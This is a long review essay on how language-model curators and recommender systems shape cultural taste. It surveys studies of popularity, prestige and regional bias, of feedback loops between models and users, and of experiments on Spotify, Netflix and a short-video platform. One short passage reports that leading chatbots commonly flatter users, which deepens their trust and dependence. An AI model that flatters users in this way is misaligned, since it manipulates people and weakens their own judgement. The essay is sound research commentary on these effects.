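A language-model curator is a conversational AI system that selects, summarises or judges works for a user. Someone who asks one for a novel about grief might get five titles, with a sentence or two on each. She has to ask for more to see a sixth, whereas on a feed she could scroll down to the fortieth suggestion. But she can also say in plain words what was wrong with the first five, which few feeds allow.

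A chatbot also gives her reasons, as a critic would. It may tell her that a novel is slow but very funny, which partly meets Wollheim's demand. But the explanation may have little to do with how the model chose those five titles. Critics also rationalise their choices, but they do so in public, where other readers can object.

A chatbot can also summarise a novel well enough that a reader never opens it. She then never finds out whether she disagrees with the summary, and nobody learns whether she would have liked the book.

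Describing tastes in words introduces its own errors. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, had three language models describe the musical tastes of 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer, each time from 15 tracks. Each employee rated twelve descriptions of their own taste and five of other people's, in random order. They rated their own higher, so the models had captured something about their tastes. But descriptions based on more rap got lower ratings, and those based on more metal got higher ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how much of each genre the person usually played. If a service used such descriptions to choose music, rap fans would be at a disadvantage. They could at least read and correct the description, which nobody can do with the list of numbers that represents their taste inside Netflix's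 recommender.

### Which works models pick

*Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways a language model used as a recommender can acquire popularity bias, a tendency to favour popular items because it has more data on them. Training on recommendation records can introduce this bias, and a model without such training still carries associations with popularity from its initial training text.

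Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, found a bias towards prestige instead. They chose 200 films: 80 that critics revere but that never reached the all-time box-office list, 80 box-office hits that critics ignored, and 40 that had both kinds of success. They then showed 20,000 pairs of films to each of eight models, two from each of four companies, and asked which film it preferred. When a pair matched an acclaimed but obscure film against a hit that critics ignored, the models chose the acclaimed film 66 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The larger model from each company had the stronger bias towards acclaim. Satyajit Ray's *Pather Panchali* ranked near the top and *Cars 2* near the bottom.

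The hits had about twelve times as many votes on IMDb as the acclaimed films, so the volume of discussion can't explain the result. Ordinary viewers rated the acclaimed films higher, which could explain some of it. The acclaimed films scored about 0.97 standard deviations above the hits before any adjustment, and about 0.70 above after Jee and Shaw adjusted for period, number of votes and viewers' ratings. The models evidently reproduce some of what Bourdieu called consecration, probably because they were trained on decades of reviews, syllabuses and lists of great films.

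The rankings changed substantially, though, when Jee and Shaw asked four of the models which film they would recommend to a general audience. The new ranking correlated with the earlier ones at only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order, whereas three ways of asking about preference had correlated with one another at about 0.85. The films a model prefers in a forced choice are therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend to someone.

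Regional bias appears more consistently, at least in older models. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral for "Top 100" lists of singers, bands, composers and other musicians, repeating each request three times in each of several languages. Americans and other Westerners dominated the lists, and very few musicians from Asia or Africa appeared. Asking in Chinese made little difference. The request itself is part of the problem, since a top 100 from an American magazine might look much the same.

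Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave small open models a list of 500 films or songs and asked for the best 20 for a user described in almost no detail. When the prompt mentioned no culture, the films were mostly Western and resembled those picked for a user described as Western. Adding a detail such as gender or nationality changed about eight of the 20 films one model picked, and three of the 20 songs. Some of those changes may have been welcome, since a recommender that ignored everything people said about themselves would be useless. The concern is that users who don't mention their culture are treated as Westerners.

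Such biases vary between models. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large differences among ten models on 100 questions that gave no good reason to choose one region over another. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 often chose one anyway, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B did so least often. The questions were not about art, but the differences suggest that companies can reduce the problem.

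### A shared taste for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) tested a claim close to the prediction that AI selection will favour whatever suits AI. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they paired a description written by a person with one written by a language model. Five models then chose between the two versions, seeing each pair in both orders. On average, they chose the model-written version about 78 per cent of the time for products, 61 per cent for paper abstracts and 63 per cent for film summaries. The models differed most from human judges on product descriptions written by GPT-4, which the models chose 77 to 95 per cent of the time and the humans 36 per cent.

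*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general leanings would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seem to favour the same style. A film distributor would therefore not need a different blurb for each chatbot, and would have a reason to let a language model write all its blurbs.

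Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to style rather than authorship. That is probably right, but a novelist whose own blurb is passed over is at a disadvantage either way. A more serious limit is that the two summaries in each pair described the same film, so the experiment doesn't show that models would choose an AI-made film over a better one. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also long out of date, and their choices were erratic. The order of the two texts typically decided about 40 per cent of the items in the runs where the researchers recorded its effect.

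### From raters to everyone, and back

Some of a model's defaults come from people its users never meet. After training a model on a vast amount of text, a company shows raters pairs of answers, asks which is better, and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they chose. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as cultural selection acting on AI.

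Training a chatbot on raters' preferences can make it favour the majority's choice more often than the raters did. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that suggests a prestige drama, and 40 per cent prefer one that suggests a sitcom. A model trained only to win such comparisons would suggest the drama every time, since the sitcom would lose more often than it won. Companies usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the effect is seldom complete. But everyone who asks without saying what they like gets something close to the majority's answer. Some users then watch the drama and write about it, others post the chatbot's text, and later models learn from both.

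Ranked feeds also have feedback loops, but a feed adapts to each user separately. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models mostly learn from all their users together, so the loop could make a whole population more alike. They hypothesize that the loop will eventually entrench false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

In their mathematical model, each person gathers evidence about some question and also hears an AI's summary of what everyone thinks. She treats the summary as independent, although her own opinion is already in it, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence. The group goes wrong when

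(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's view as no less reliable than one's own. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25 and everyone eventually finds the truth. With weights of 0.2 it is 4, and the group settles on a confident mistake. Taste has no correct value to miss, so only part of this carries over: people could grow surer and more alike without anyone having read another book.

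Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model with access to everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) report in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* that simulated debaters tend to drift towards the model's default stance and to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. A simulated group like this one can therefore converge for reasons that have little to do with its members' influence on one another.

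To get evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. They call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. None of it concerns books, films or music, so the claim that AI will lock in people's taste is still a forecast.

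### How people's judgements follow

There is better evidence for one link in the loop, the effect of a biased machine on the person using it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. The first group glanced at sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but the group answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled sets sad 65 per cent of the time, because favouring the more common answer helps predict noisy data.

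New participants then judged sets of faces and saw a partner's answer after giving each of their own. The researchers varied both who the partner was and who the participants thought it was. The table gives the percentage of sets that participants called sad before they saw the partner's answer.

| Real partner | What participants were told | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7 | 61.4 |
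| AI | A person | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| People | AI | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the machine's stronger bias and the label "AI" made people more biased. People judged each set before the partner did, so they had learned the bias rather than simply copying answers. In another experiment, people learned as much from an accurate algorithm as from a biased one, but underestimated how much the biased one had influenced them.

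A further experiment used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted financial managers as white men 85 per cent of the time. After seeing these pictures for a second and a half each, participants picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent. The choices of a group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such effects last. Guessing someone's job is also different from enjoying a song, although a chatbot that keeps calling one kind of novel "serious" could plausibly influence readers in a similar way.

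### Absorbing, widening and refusing

One reply to these worries is that cultures have absorbed new media before, though this precedent is more reassuring about whether culture will survive than about who will direct it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how printing spread bibles in everyday languages, which helped bring about the Reformation and in time changed literacy, art and the power of states. Societies reorganised around the press, and few people today would want to be without it. But people did the writing and choosing throughout, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change.

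Another reply is that AI widens access. A viewer who has never studied film can ask a chatbot why anyone admires *Pather Panchali*, get an answer in her own language, and ask again if she didn't follow it. That would spread some of what Bourdieu called cultural capital to people who didn't inherit it. The prestige bias that Jee and Shaw found might help, since it could lead the chatbot to mention films that few people around her have heard of. Testing models alone can't establish whether users go on to watch those films.

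People can also reject culture they know was made by AI. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports that raters had little preference between unlabelled human and AI text, but were biased against text labelled as AI-generated, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Badges like Spotify's give people the chance to act on this bias. Yet the participants who judged faces gave more weight to a partner they believed was an AI. People may well reject AI as an author while trusting it as an adviser, in which case labels on songs and books would do little to limit the influence of AI curators.

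People are also less likely to refuse a pleasant product. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that flattering answers were common across leading chatbots. Flattery made users trust and depend on the chatbot more and less willing to repair a quarrel with another person. This is some of the most direct evidence for Sahoo's third mechanism, although it concerns personal conflicts rather than taste.

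Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI has made it easier to describe a culture but harder to forecast how it will change, because the models researchers use to study culture are now part of it. This should lower confidence equally in predictions that AI will displace people from choosing their own culture and in assurances that little will change.

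The experiments measured biased selections and short-term influence, but the forecast is about who controls culture. Researchers could test that more directly. Suppose readers grew tired of prestige dramas and said so in reviews and conversations. If chatbots stopped suggesting such dramas within a year or two, people would still be in control. If chatbots kept suggesting them, and later models learned mainly from text that earlier models had written, that would be early evidence for the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues.

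## Do recommendations change what people like?

Some economists think recommenders serve existing tastes, while some researchers think they create new ones. Experiments should help resolve this factual disagreement, but researchers can observe what people choose and not what they like. Suppose a streaming service starts recommending fado, a melancholy Portuguese style of song, to a woman who has never played it, and a month later she plays it every day. She may play it only because it is at the top of her screen, which is an exposure effect. She could also have liked fado whenever she first heard it, which is preference discovery, or have come to like it by hearing it so often, which is preference change.

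### When the recommendations stop

If the listener plays fado only because the service recommends it, she should go back to her old music once the recommendations stop. If she discovered that she already liked fado, or came to like it, she should keep playing it, and search for it by name if she has to. A lasting effect therefore rules out exposure alone, but it doesn't show whether her taste changed.

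To tell whether recommendations change people's tastes or only help people discover them, researchers would need to compare people with different listening histories. Suppose a music service recommended fado to one randomly chosen group and bluegrass to another for months, then stopped and gave everyone a good sample of both. If the recommendations had only helped people discover their tastes, the bluegrass group would soon find out how much they liked fado, and the two groups would end up with similar tastes. If the months of listening had changed people's tastes, the groups would still differ.

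| What the recommendations did | After they stop | After everyone has sampled both |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | Old choices return | No difference between groups |
| Preference discovery | New choices last | The difference soon disappears |
| Preference change | New choices last, at least for a while | A difference remains |

Real behaviour would be messier, because acquired tastes can fade and people tire of things they truly like. On most platforms the recommendations also never quite stop. After this woman has listened to fado for a month, the recommender will keep offering it because of her listening history.

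### What people learn from what they are offered

Discovery sounds harmless, but a service's choice of what to offer also affects what people find out about themselves. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a person whose tastes never change but who doesn't know what they are. Everything she tries combines several features, and she experiences only the total:

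enjoyment = baseline + her liking for each feature present + chance

She then works out what she likes from everything she has tried so far, using least squares, the standard statistical method for separating the effects of several causes. She therefore judges her own past far more carefully than most people do. Even so, she learns little about how much she likes each feature if the same features always appear together.

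Suppose a viewer has watched ten Korean films, nine of them thrillers. The table shows her uncertainty about each liking, as a multiple of the variance of the chance term, and how one more film would reduce it.

| Eleventh film | Uncertainty about Korean films | Uncertainty about thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Another Korean thriller | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| A thriller from elsewhere | 0.53 | 0.53 |

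A viewer who has mostly watched Korean thrillers learns almost nothing about her tastes from another one, while a thriller from elsewhere halves her uncertainty about whether she likes thrillers and whether she likes Korean work. Della Lena and colleagues prove more generally that a provider who knows what she has consumed, but not her tastes, can slow her learning most by offering more of the most common combination of features in her history. They link this to the popularity bias of recommenders, although "popular" in their model means common in her own history, not among other people.

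A viewer can also stop learning about her own tastes altogether. Suppose she thinks that a film being Korean adds 3 points to her enjoyment and being a thriller adds 1, when the reverse is true. A Korean thriller gives her 4 points on average, as she expected, so she could watch a hundred of them without noticing her mistake.

In this model, a person's opinions about what she likes can shift for years, sometimes becoming less accurate, while her tastes stay the same. A pleasant surprise can even raise her opinion of something she already overrates, because she can't tell which feature caused the surprise. A change in her opinions therefore doesn't prove that her tastes have changed. The final stage of the fado and bluegrass test would also need a varied sample of each genre. Otherwise, the groups might still differ only because some people hadn't yet learned what they liked.

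### Expectations and ratings

The MovieLens experiment gives some of the best evidence of discovery. Aridor and colleagues found that recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page from 1.2 per cent to 5.7 per cent, whereas asking about the film in a survey did not. They also found signs that watching a film changed what users expected of similar films, but no signs that a recommendation alone did. Users seem to have learned about individual films from recommendations and about their wider tastes from watching.

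The researchers asked only about films that a user had not yet watched, so they missed users whom a recommendation had persuaded to watch a film right away. As a result, they probably understated how much recommendations changed people's expectations.

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how people judge things after trying them. In two of them, people saw a recommender's prediction of how much they would like a television programme, then watched it and rated it immediately. Their ratings moved towards the prediction, and when the researchers distorted the predictions by different amounts, the ratings shifted in proportion. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull that a number seen beforehand has on a later judgement. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender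 was, so it was not only due to seeing a number.

Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that people partly construct their preferences on the spot. That may be right, but people could also give a programme a higher rating without enjoying it more. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing the prediction as a picture instead of a number weakened its effect on ratings without removing it. Part of the effect came from the prediction and the rating using the same kind of scale. For example, someone who has just read "4.5 stars" may give "4 stars" to a programme she would otherwise have called quite good.

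A viewer may also be unsure how much she enjoyed a middling episode and treat a trusted system's prediction as evidence, which would explain why its reliability mattered. In that case, she has misjudged her taste rather than changed it. Choosing to watch the next episode a month later, with no prediction on the screen, would be a better sign that her preferences had changed.

Even a short-lived effect can distort the ratings a platform collects. According to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, these distorted ratings make later recommendations worse.

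### A month of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, tested people again after the recommendations had stopped. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not keen listeners to electronic music, and analysed the answers of 94. Participants listened as usual for four weeks, heard a three-minute mix every weekday for the next four, and heard no mixes for the last four. One group's mixes covered twenty kinds of electronic music, and the other's contained only trance, a fast style of dance music.

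The researchers asked how often people would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music, and scored the answers from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). Openness rose slightly by the end of the month of mixes, with a borderline significant effect size of 0.54 (0.50 means no difference). Four weeks after the last mix, the effect size was 0.52 and no longer significant. Hearing more varied music made no detectable difference to openness.

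This is weak evidence either way. The twenty mixes added up to one hour of music, and the median score was already 4 out of 5 at the start, so many people's scores had little room to rise. Everyone in the study heard mixes, so the arrival of summer or the repeated questionnaires could explain the small rise.

People's knowledge of the genre changed more durably. At the start, 79 per cent of the group with varied mixes disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. By the end of the mixes only about half disagreed, and the share was still about half four weeks later. The trance group's answers hardly changed. The varied mixes also made people more curious. After a typical session, 15 people in that group opened the playlist of full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group, although they liked the music no better. Porcaro and colleagues therefore found clearer signs that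 people learned what electronic music includes than that they came to like it.

### Six weeks of a chosen genre

In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) looked at what people played on Spotify as well as what they said. Participants picked a genre they were curious about from a list of thirteen, with the genres furthest from their current tastes at the top. The most common choice was classical. Over six weeks they received playlists from the genre they had picked. After the first playlist, they could use a slider to choose between songs typical of the genre and songs closer to what they already played. Of the 338 people who completed at least two sessions, 251 finished all four.

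The researchers used Spotify's figures for energy, mood, danceability and acousticness to measure the distance between each person's most-played tracks and the chosen genre. People's starting distances ranged from about 0 to 1, and the distance fell by 0.034 on average, a statistically significant but small change.

Liang and Willemsen accept that something other than their tool, such as regression to the mean, might have moved people's listening towards the genres they picked. People tended to pick genres far from what they happened to be playing in February, so almost any change in their listening by March could have brought them closer. But the researchers had randomly given some people a first playlist of songs typical of the genre and others a more personalised one. The people who started with typical songs moved further towards the genre. Outside events should have affected both groups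 equally, so the playlists probably had some effect.

The change in people's most-played tracks may only reflect exposure, since the researchers had asked them to listen to the playlists and those songs could end up among the tracks they played most. Daily Spotify users changed less, as one would expect if the playlists made up a smaller share of their listening. Participants found the playlists more helpful over the sessions but not more satisfying, though one might expect them to enjoy the later playlists more if they were learning to love classical music. A measurement a few months after the last playlist would have been more informative than the one at six weeks.

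### The sleep reminders

The largest of these experiments began in 2022, when one of China's biggest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

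The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign, and overall use by 2.18 per cent. These are averages for the whole boosted group, but only 18.5 per cent of that group received a reminder, against 2.3 per cent of the comparison group. If the whole effect came from those extra 16 per cent, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent, a surprisingly large effect for one clip in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day.

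The effects also outlasted the campaign. Weekly late-night use was 13.8 per cent higher in the campaign week, 6.9 per cent higher in the next and 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after that. Overall use stayed a little under 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed latent demand, meaning that some users already wanted more celebrity videos than the recommender had been giving them. In their model, the platform changes its recommendations only when new data move its estimate of a user's taste by more than a threshold. Suppose a user wants celebrity videos to make up 30 per cent of her feed, but the system's estimate is 10 per cent and its threshold is 5 points. Because the system rarely shows her such videos, ordinary data might close only a tenth of the gap. That moves the estimate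 by 2 points, which is too little to change her recommendations. If her response to the reminder closes half the gap, the estimate moves by 10 points and the system starts showing her more. The boost is over by then, but the new recommendations continue.

On this account the platform discovered an existing preference, but the model assumes tastes are fixed, so it can't rule out preference change. A single clip probably didn't change anyone's taste much, but the weeks of altered recommendations that followed might have, even if the recommender was at first responding to an existing taste.

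The data suggest that the recommender changed its behaviour. The more closely a category of video was associated with celebrity content in people's earlier feeds, the more its share of recommendations tended to rise. Live broadcasts, which the campaign's changes to the video feed did not cover, gained no viewing time, which makes it less likely that people had simply come to like the app more.

The evidence of hidden demand for celebrity videos in particular is much weaker. Their share of recommendations rose by 1.5 per cent during the campaign, from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent of the feed, and by only 0.6 per cent over the next eight weeks. Games gained 3.9 per cent in both periods, and astrology about 3 per cent. The model also implies that the recommender had most to learn about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point in that direction,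 but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch what the platform showed them. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, so that a football fan, for example, would get the football clips she likes best. Later viewing hours might also explain some of the increase. The recommender takes the time of day into account, and people awake at 3 a.m. may watch more games and anime and skip less. If the reminders got people into the habit of staying up, the mix of videos could have changed without the platform learning anything new about their tastes. Researchers could check this by comparing only videos shown at the same hour.

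The share of recommended celebrity videos that people watched is more direct evidence of whether their preferences changed. If the recommender had found an existing taste, people should have watched the extra videos readily from the start, and if the taste was growing, the share they watched should have risen over the weeks. During the campaign, the number of celebrity videos recommended rose by 4.9 per cent and the number watched by 5.7 per cent, so the share watched rose by about 0.8 per cent. Over the next eight weeks, the corresponding increases were 2.1 and 3.3 per cent, and the share watched was about 1.1 per cent higher than in the comparison group. The increase from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent is barely any growth, though an eight-week average could hide some.

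Neither explanation easily accounts for the fading of the effect. If the platform had corrected a mistake about a stable taste, the benefit should have lasted, and if people were acquiring a taste, it should have grown. Luo and colleagues note that the recommender learns from all its users together, so the comparison group's feeds may also have improved, which would shrink the difference. A habit of staying up late that gradually faded would produce much the same pattern. On balance, the experiment is good evidence that a brief campaign can alter a recommender for weeks, but it offers little sign that people's tastes changed. Testing whether the people themselves had changed would require a period in which both groups received the same recommendations.

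### From weeks to years

Most of these studies lasted between an hour and three months, but a taste for jazz or difficult novels may take years to form, as in Knight's model of familiarity. The Netflix estimates use longer viewing histories, though recommenders had already influenced them.

How much a short study misses depends mainly on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each month of recommendations raises someone's liking for fado by one point on a hundred-point scale. If half of the accumulated gain fades each month, the total will never exceed two points. If nothing fades, it will reach 36 points after three years. A four-week study would find the same one-point gain in both cases. Measuring again months later would therefore be more useful than measuring very precisely on the last day.

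A streaming service could run the fado and bluegrass comparison on new subscribers, because its recommender would not yet have influenced them. With their consent, it would randomly assign them to four groups. For a year, one group would get extra fado and another extra bluegrass. A third would get a varied sample of both in the first month and no extra songs after that. The fourth would use the service as usual. Beforehand, everyone would rate unfamiliar songs from both genres without seeing titles, artists' names or predictions.

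After a year, the service would stop the extra songs and remove that year's listening from the data its recommender uses, so it wouldn't keep recommending fado to the fado group. Six months later, everyone would rate a new set of songs. They would then hear several varied hours of both genres and rate more songs, and do so again a year or two after that.

If the fado group still liked fado more than the others did after everyone had sampled it, that would be good evidence of preference change. If the group that got only a sample in the first month liked fado as much as people who had heard it all year, a short trial had been enough, which would suggest discovery. The final samples might also change people's tastes, so it would matter how quickly the bluegrass group caught up. People can discover a liking within a few songs, but if the fado group had needed a year to acquire theirs, the others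 shouldn't be able to acquire it in an afternoon.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group. If 60 per cent dropped out, they would have to start with about 4,000 in each. Porcaro's study, with fewer than 50 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more. A large streaming service could easily find enough volunteers, but for a year it would have to give some of them recommendations it expected them to like less. It would probably also have to limit the study to adults, although teenagers' tastes may well be easier to change.

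## Do recommendations concentrate attention on fewer works?

A recommender can change which works succeed without changing anyone's taste. People who worry that recommendations narrow culture may mean that each person hears a smaller range of music, or that listeners as a whole concentrate on fewer songs. These two measures can move in opposite directions.

Suppose four people each play ten tracks a week. At first, each person plays a single favourite song, different from everyone else's. A recommender then leads each of them to spend half their plays on something new. The table gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration calculated by squaring each song's share of all plays and adding the results. It is 1 when one song gets every play and 0.25 when four songs get equal shares.

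| | What each person plays | One person's concentration | Everyone's concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | Own favourite ten times | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All four get the same new song | Own favourite five times, the shared song five times | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Each gets a different new song | Own favourite five times, the new song five times | 0.50 | 0.13 |

If all four listeners get the same new song, each person's listening becomes more varied, but total listening becomes more concentrated because that song takes half of all plays. If each gets a different new song, total listening spreads out. Nobody can tell which has happened by looking at one person's history.

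### Charts and early recommenders

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested what happens when people can see what others have chosen. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

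In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who saw no counts. The hits also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues judged a song's quality by how well it did among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could rank almost anywhere.

The researchers ran the experiment first with the songs in random order on a grid, then with the songs in a single column, from most to least downloaded. Inequality and unpredictability were greater with the column. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger signal about other people's choices. But songs at the top of a column are also easier to reach, so some of the difference may come from position alone, as it would in a ranked feed.

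In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not hold across the market as a whole.

Everyone in one of these worlds saw the same chart, whereas a recommender can show each person something different. That does not necessarily spread attention more widely. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar showed that recommendations can lead each person to new products while concentrating total sales, because software often sends similar people to the same products. They also found that basic design choices affect the outcome. Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar later ran a randomised experiment at an online retailer. The recommender left each shopper's purchases as varied as before or slightly more varied, but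 it made total sales less varied.

### Two studies of Spotify

Two studies from 2020 found that Spotify's recommendations were associated with narrower individual listening. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying subscribers in July 2019. They represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, learned from about 850 million playlists, so that songs people often put on the same playlist have similar lists. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the midpoint of all her songs. The score is close to 1 if everything she plays is alike, and about 0.71 if she divides her time equally between two songs with no similarity.

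The researchers measured how varied each person's listening was, separately for music they had found themselves and music Spotify had chosen. For the great majority, Spotify's choices were less varied. Subscribers whose listening broadened over the previous year had mostly moved away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists. Spotify has a commercial reason to care about variety. At similar levels of activity, people with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service, and those on the free version were up to 35 points more likely to start paying.

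None of this establishes that recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. Someone who wants quiet piano music while she works may choose a Spotify playlist because everything on it sounds the same. The music "chosen by Spotify" also included playlists by human editors. And the study measured only the variety in each person's listening, so it doesn't show whether total listening was concentrated on a few songs.

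*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Over two weeks in 2019, they saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, software picked the ten based mainly on each person's music history. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

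Personal recommendations on Spotify raised podcast streams by 28.90 per cent, mostly because more people tried a podcast. Among people who streamed something, individual listening was 11.51 per cent less varied across the 13 podcast categories. Differences between listeners in what they heard grew by 5.96 per cent.

The fall in individual variety is less certain than the rise in streams. The two groups of people who streamed something were not quite comparable, since personal recommendations had drawn in some who would otherwise have played nothing. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect for people who would have streamed a podcast either way, and still found a fall. But some podcasts belong to several categories, and the researchers split each stream among them, so one podcast listed under both comedy and true crime counts as more varied listening than one listed under comedy alone.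 They couldn't tell how much of the fall came from people picking podcasts with fewer categories.

They also found that streams from other parts of the app rose by 10.47 per cent, and suggest that recommendations may affect what people look for on their own. But Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone had played or followed a podcast, so a simpler explanation is that people who liked their first episode went to the search page or their library to find the next.

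### Sixty days on Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on concentration, which followed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze its recommender at the start for one group and gave the other group every improvement it released during the period. These were routine changes, such as a different model for ranking titles, new weights on plays and ratings, and separate rankers for particular parts of the app. Netflix designed none of them to favour either popular or less popular titles.

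With the improved recommender, the concentration of Netflix's recommendations fell by 5.7 per cent and the concentration of plays by 1.2 per cent. A fall of 1.2 per cent is small, about the difference between plays split equally among 100 titles and plays split equally among 101. Plays presumably changed less because people can ignore what Netflix recommends, search for a title by name or continue a series they have started.

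Aridor and colleagues divided titles by the number of plays they received. The top 5 per cent lost share, and nearly all of it went to the next 45 per cent. The bottom half's share barely changed.

Viewing hours also rose by 0.37 per cent, plays by 0.62 per cent and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2 per cent. So each person's viewing became a little more varied and total viewing a little less concentrated, as in the example where each listener gets a different new song. The number of days on which people watched rose by 0.21 per cent, about a twentieth of what Zielnicki and colleagues estimated Netflix would lose by going back to matrix factorisation.

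It is unclear whether the extra titles were better suited to the people who played them. Subscribers watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. But the share of played titles that they watched for that long fell slightly, and so did the share that got a thumbs-up, although the ratio of positive to negative ratings stayed about the same. People tend to like later titles less than the first ones they try, so trying more titles would lower the average even if the recommendations had improved.

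### How better guesses spread attention

Aridor and colleagues use popularity bias to explain the shift. A recommender defaults to popular works when it has only weak evidence about what someone wants, and can recommend less popular ones when it has better evidence.

Suppose, for example, that 900 of a service's 1,000 listeners want pop and 100 want jazz, and the software identifies each person's taste correctly 80 per cent of the time. It will label 80 jazz fans and 180 pop fans as jazz fans. Fewer than a third of the people with that label want jazz, so the software does best by recommending pop to everybody. If its accuracy rises to 95 per cent, the label covers 95 jazz fans and only 45 pop fans, so recommending jazz to that group becomes worthwhile.

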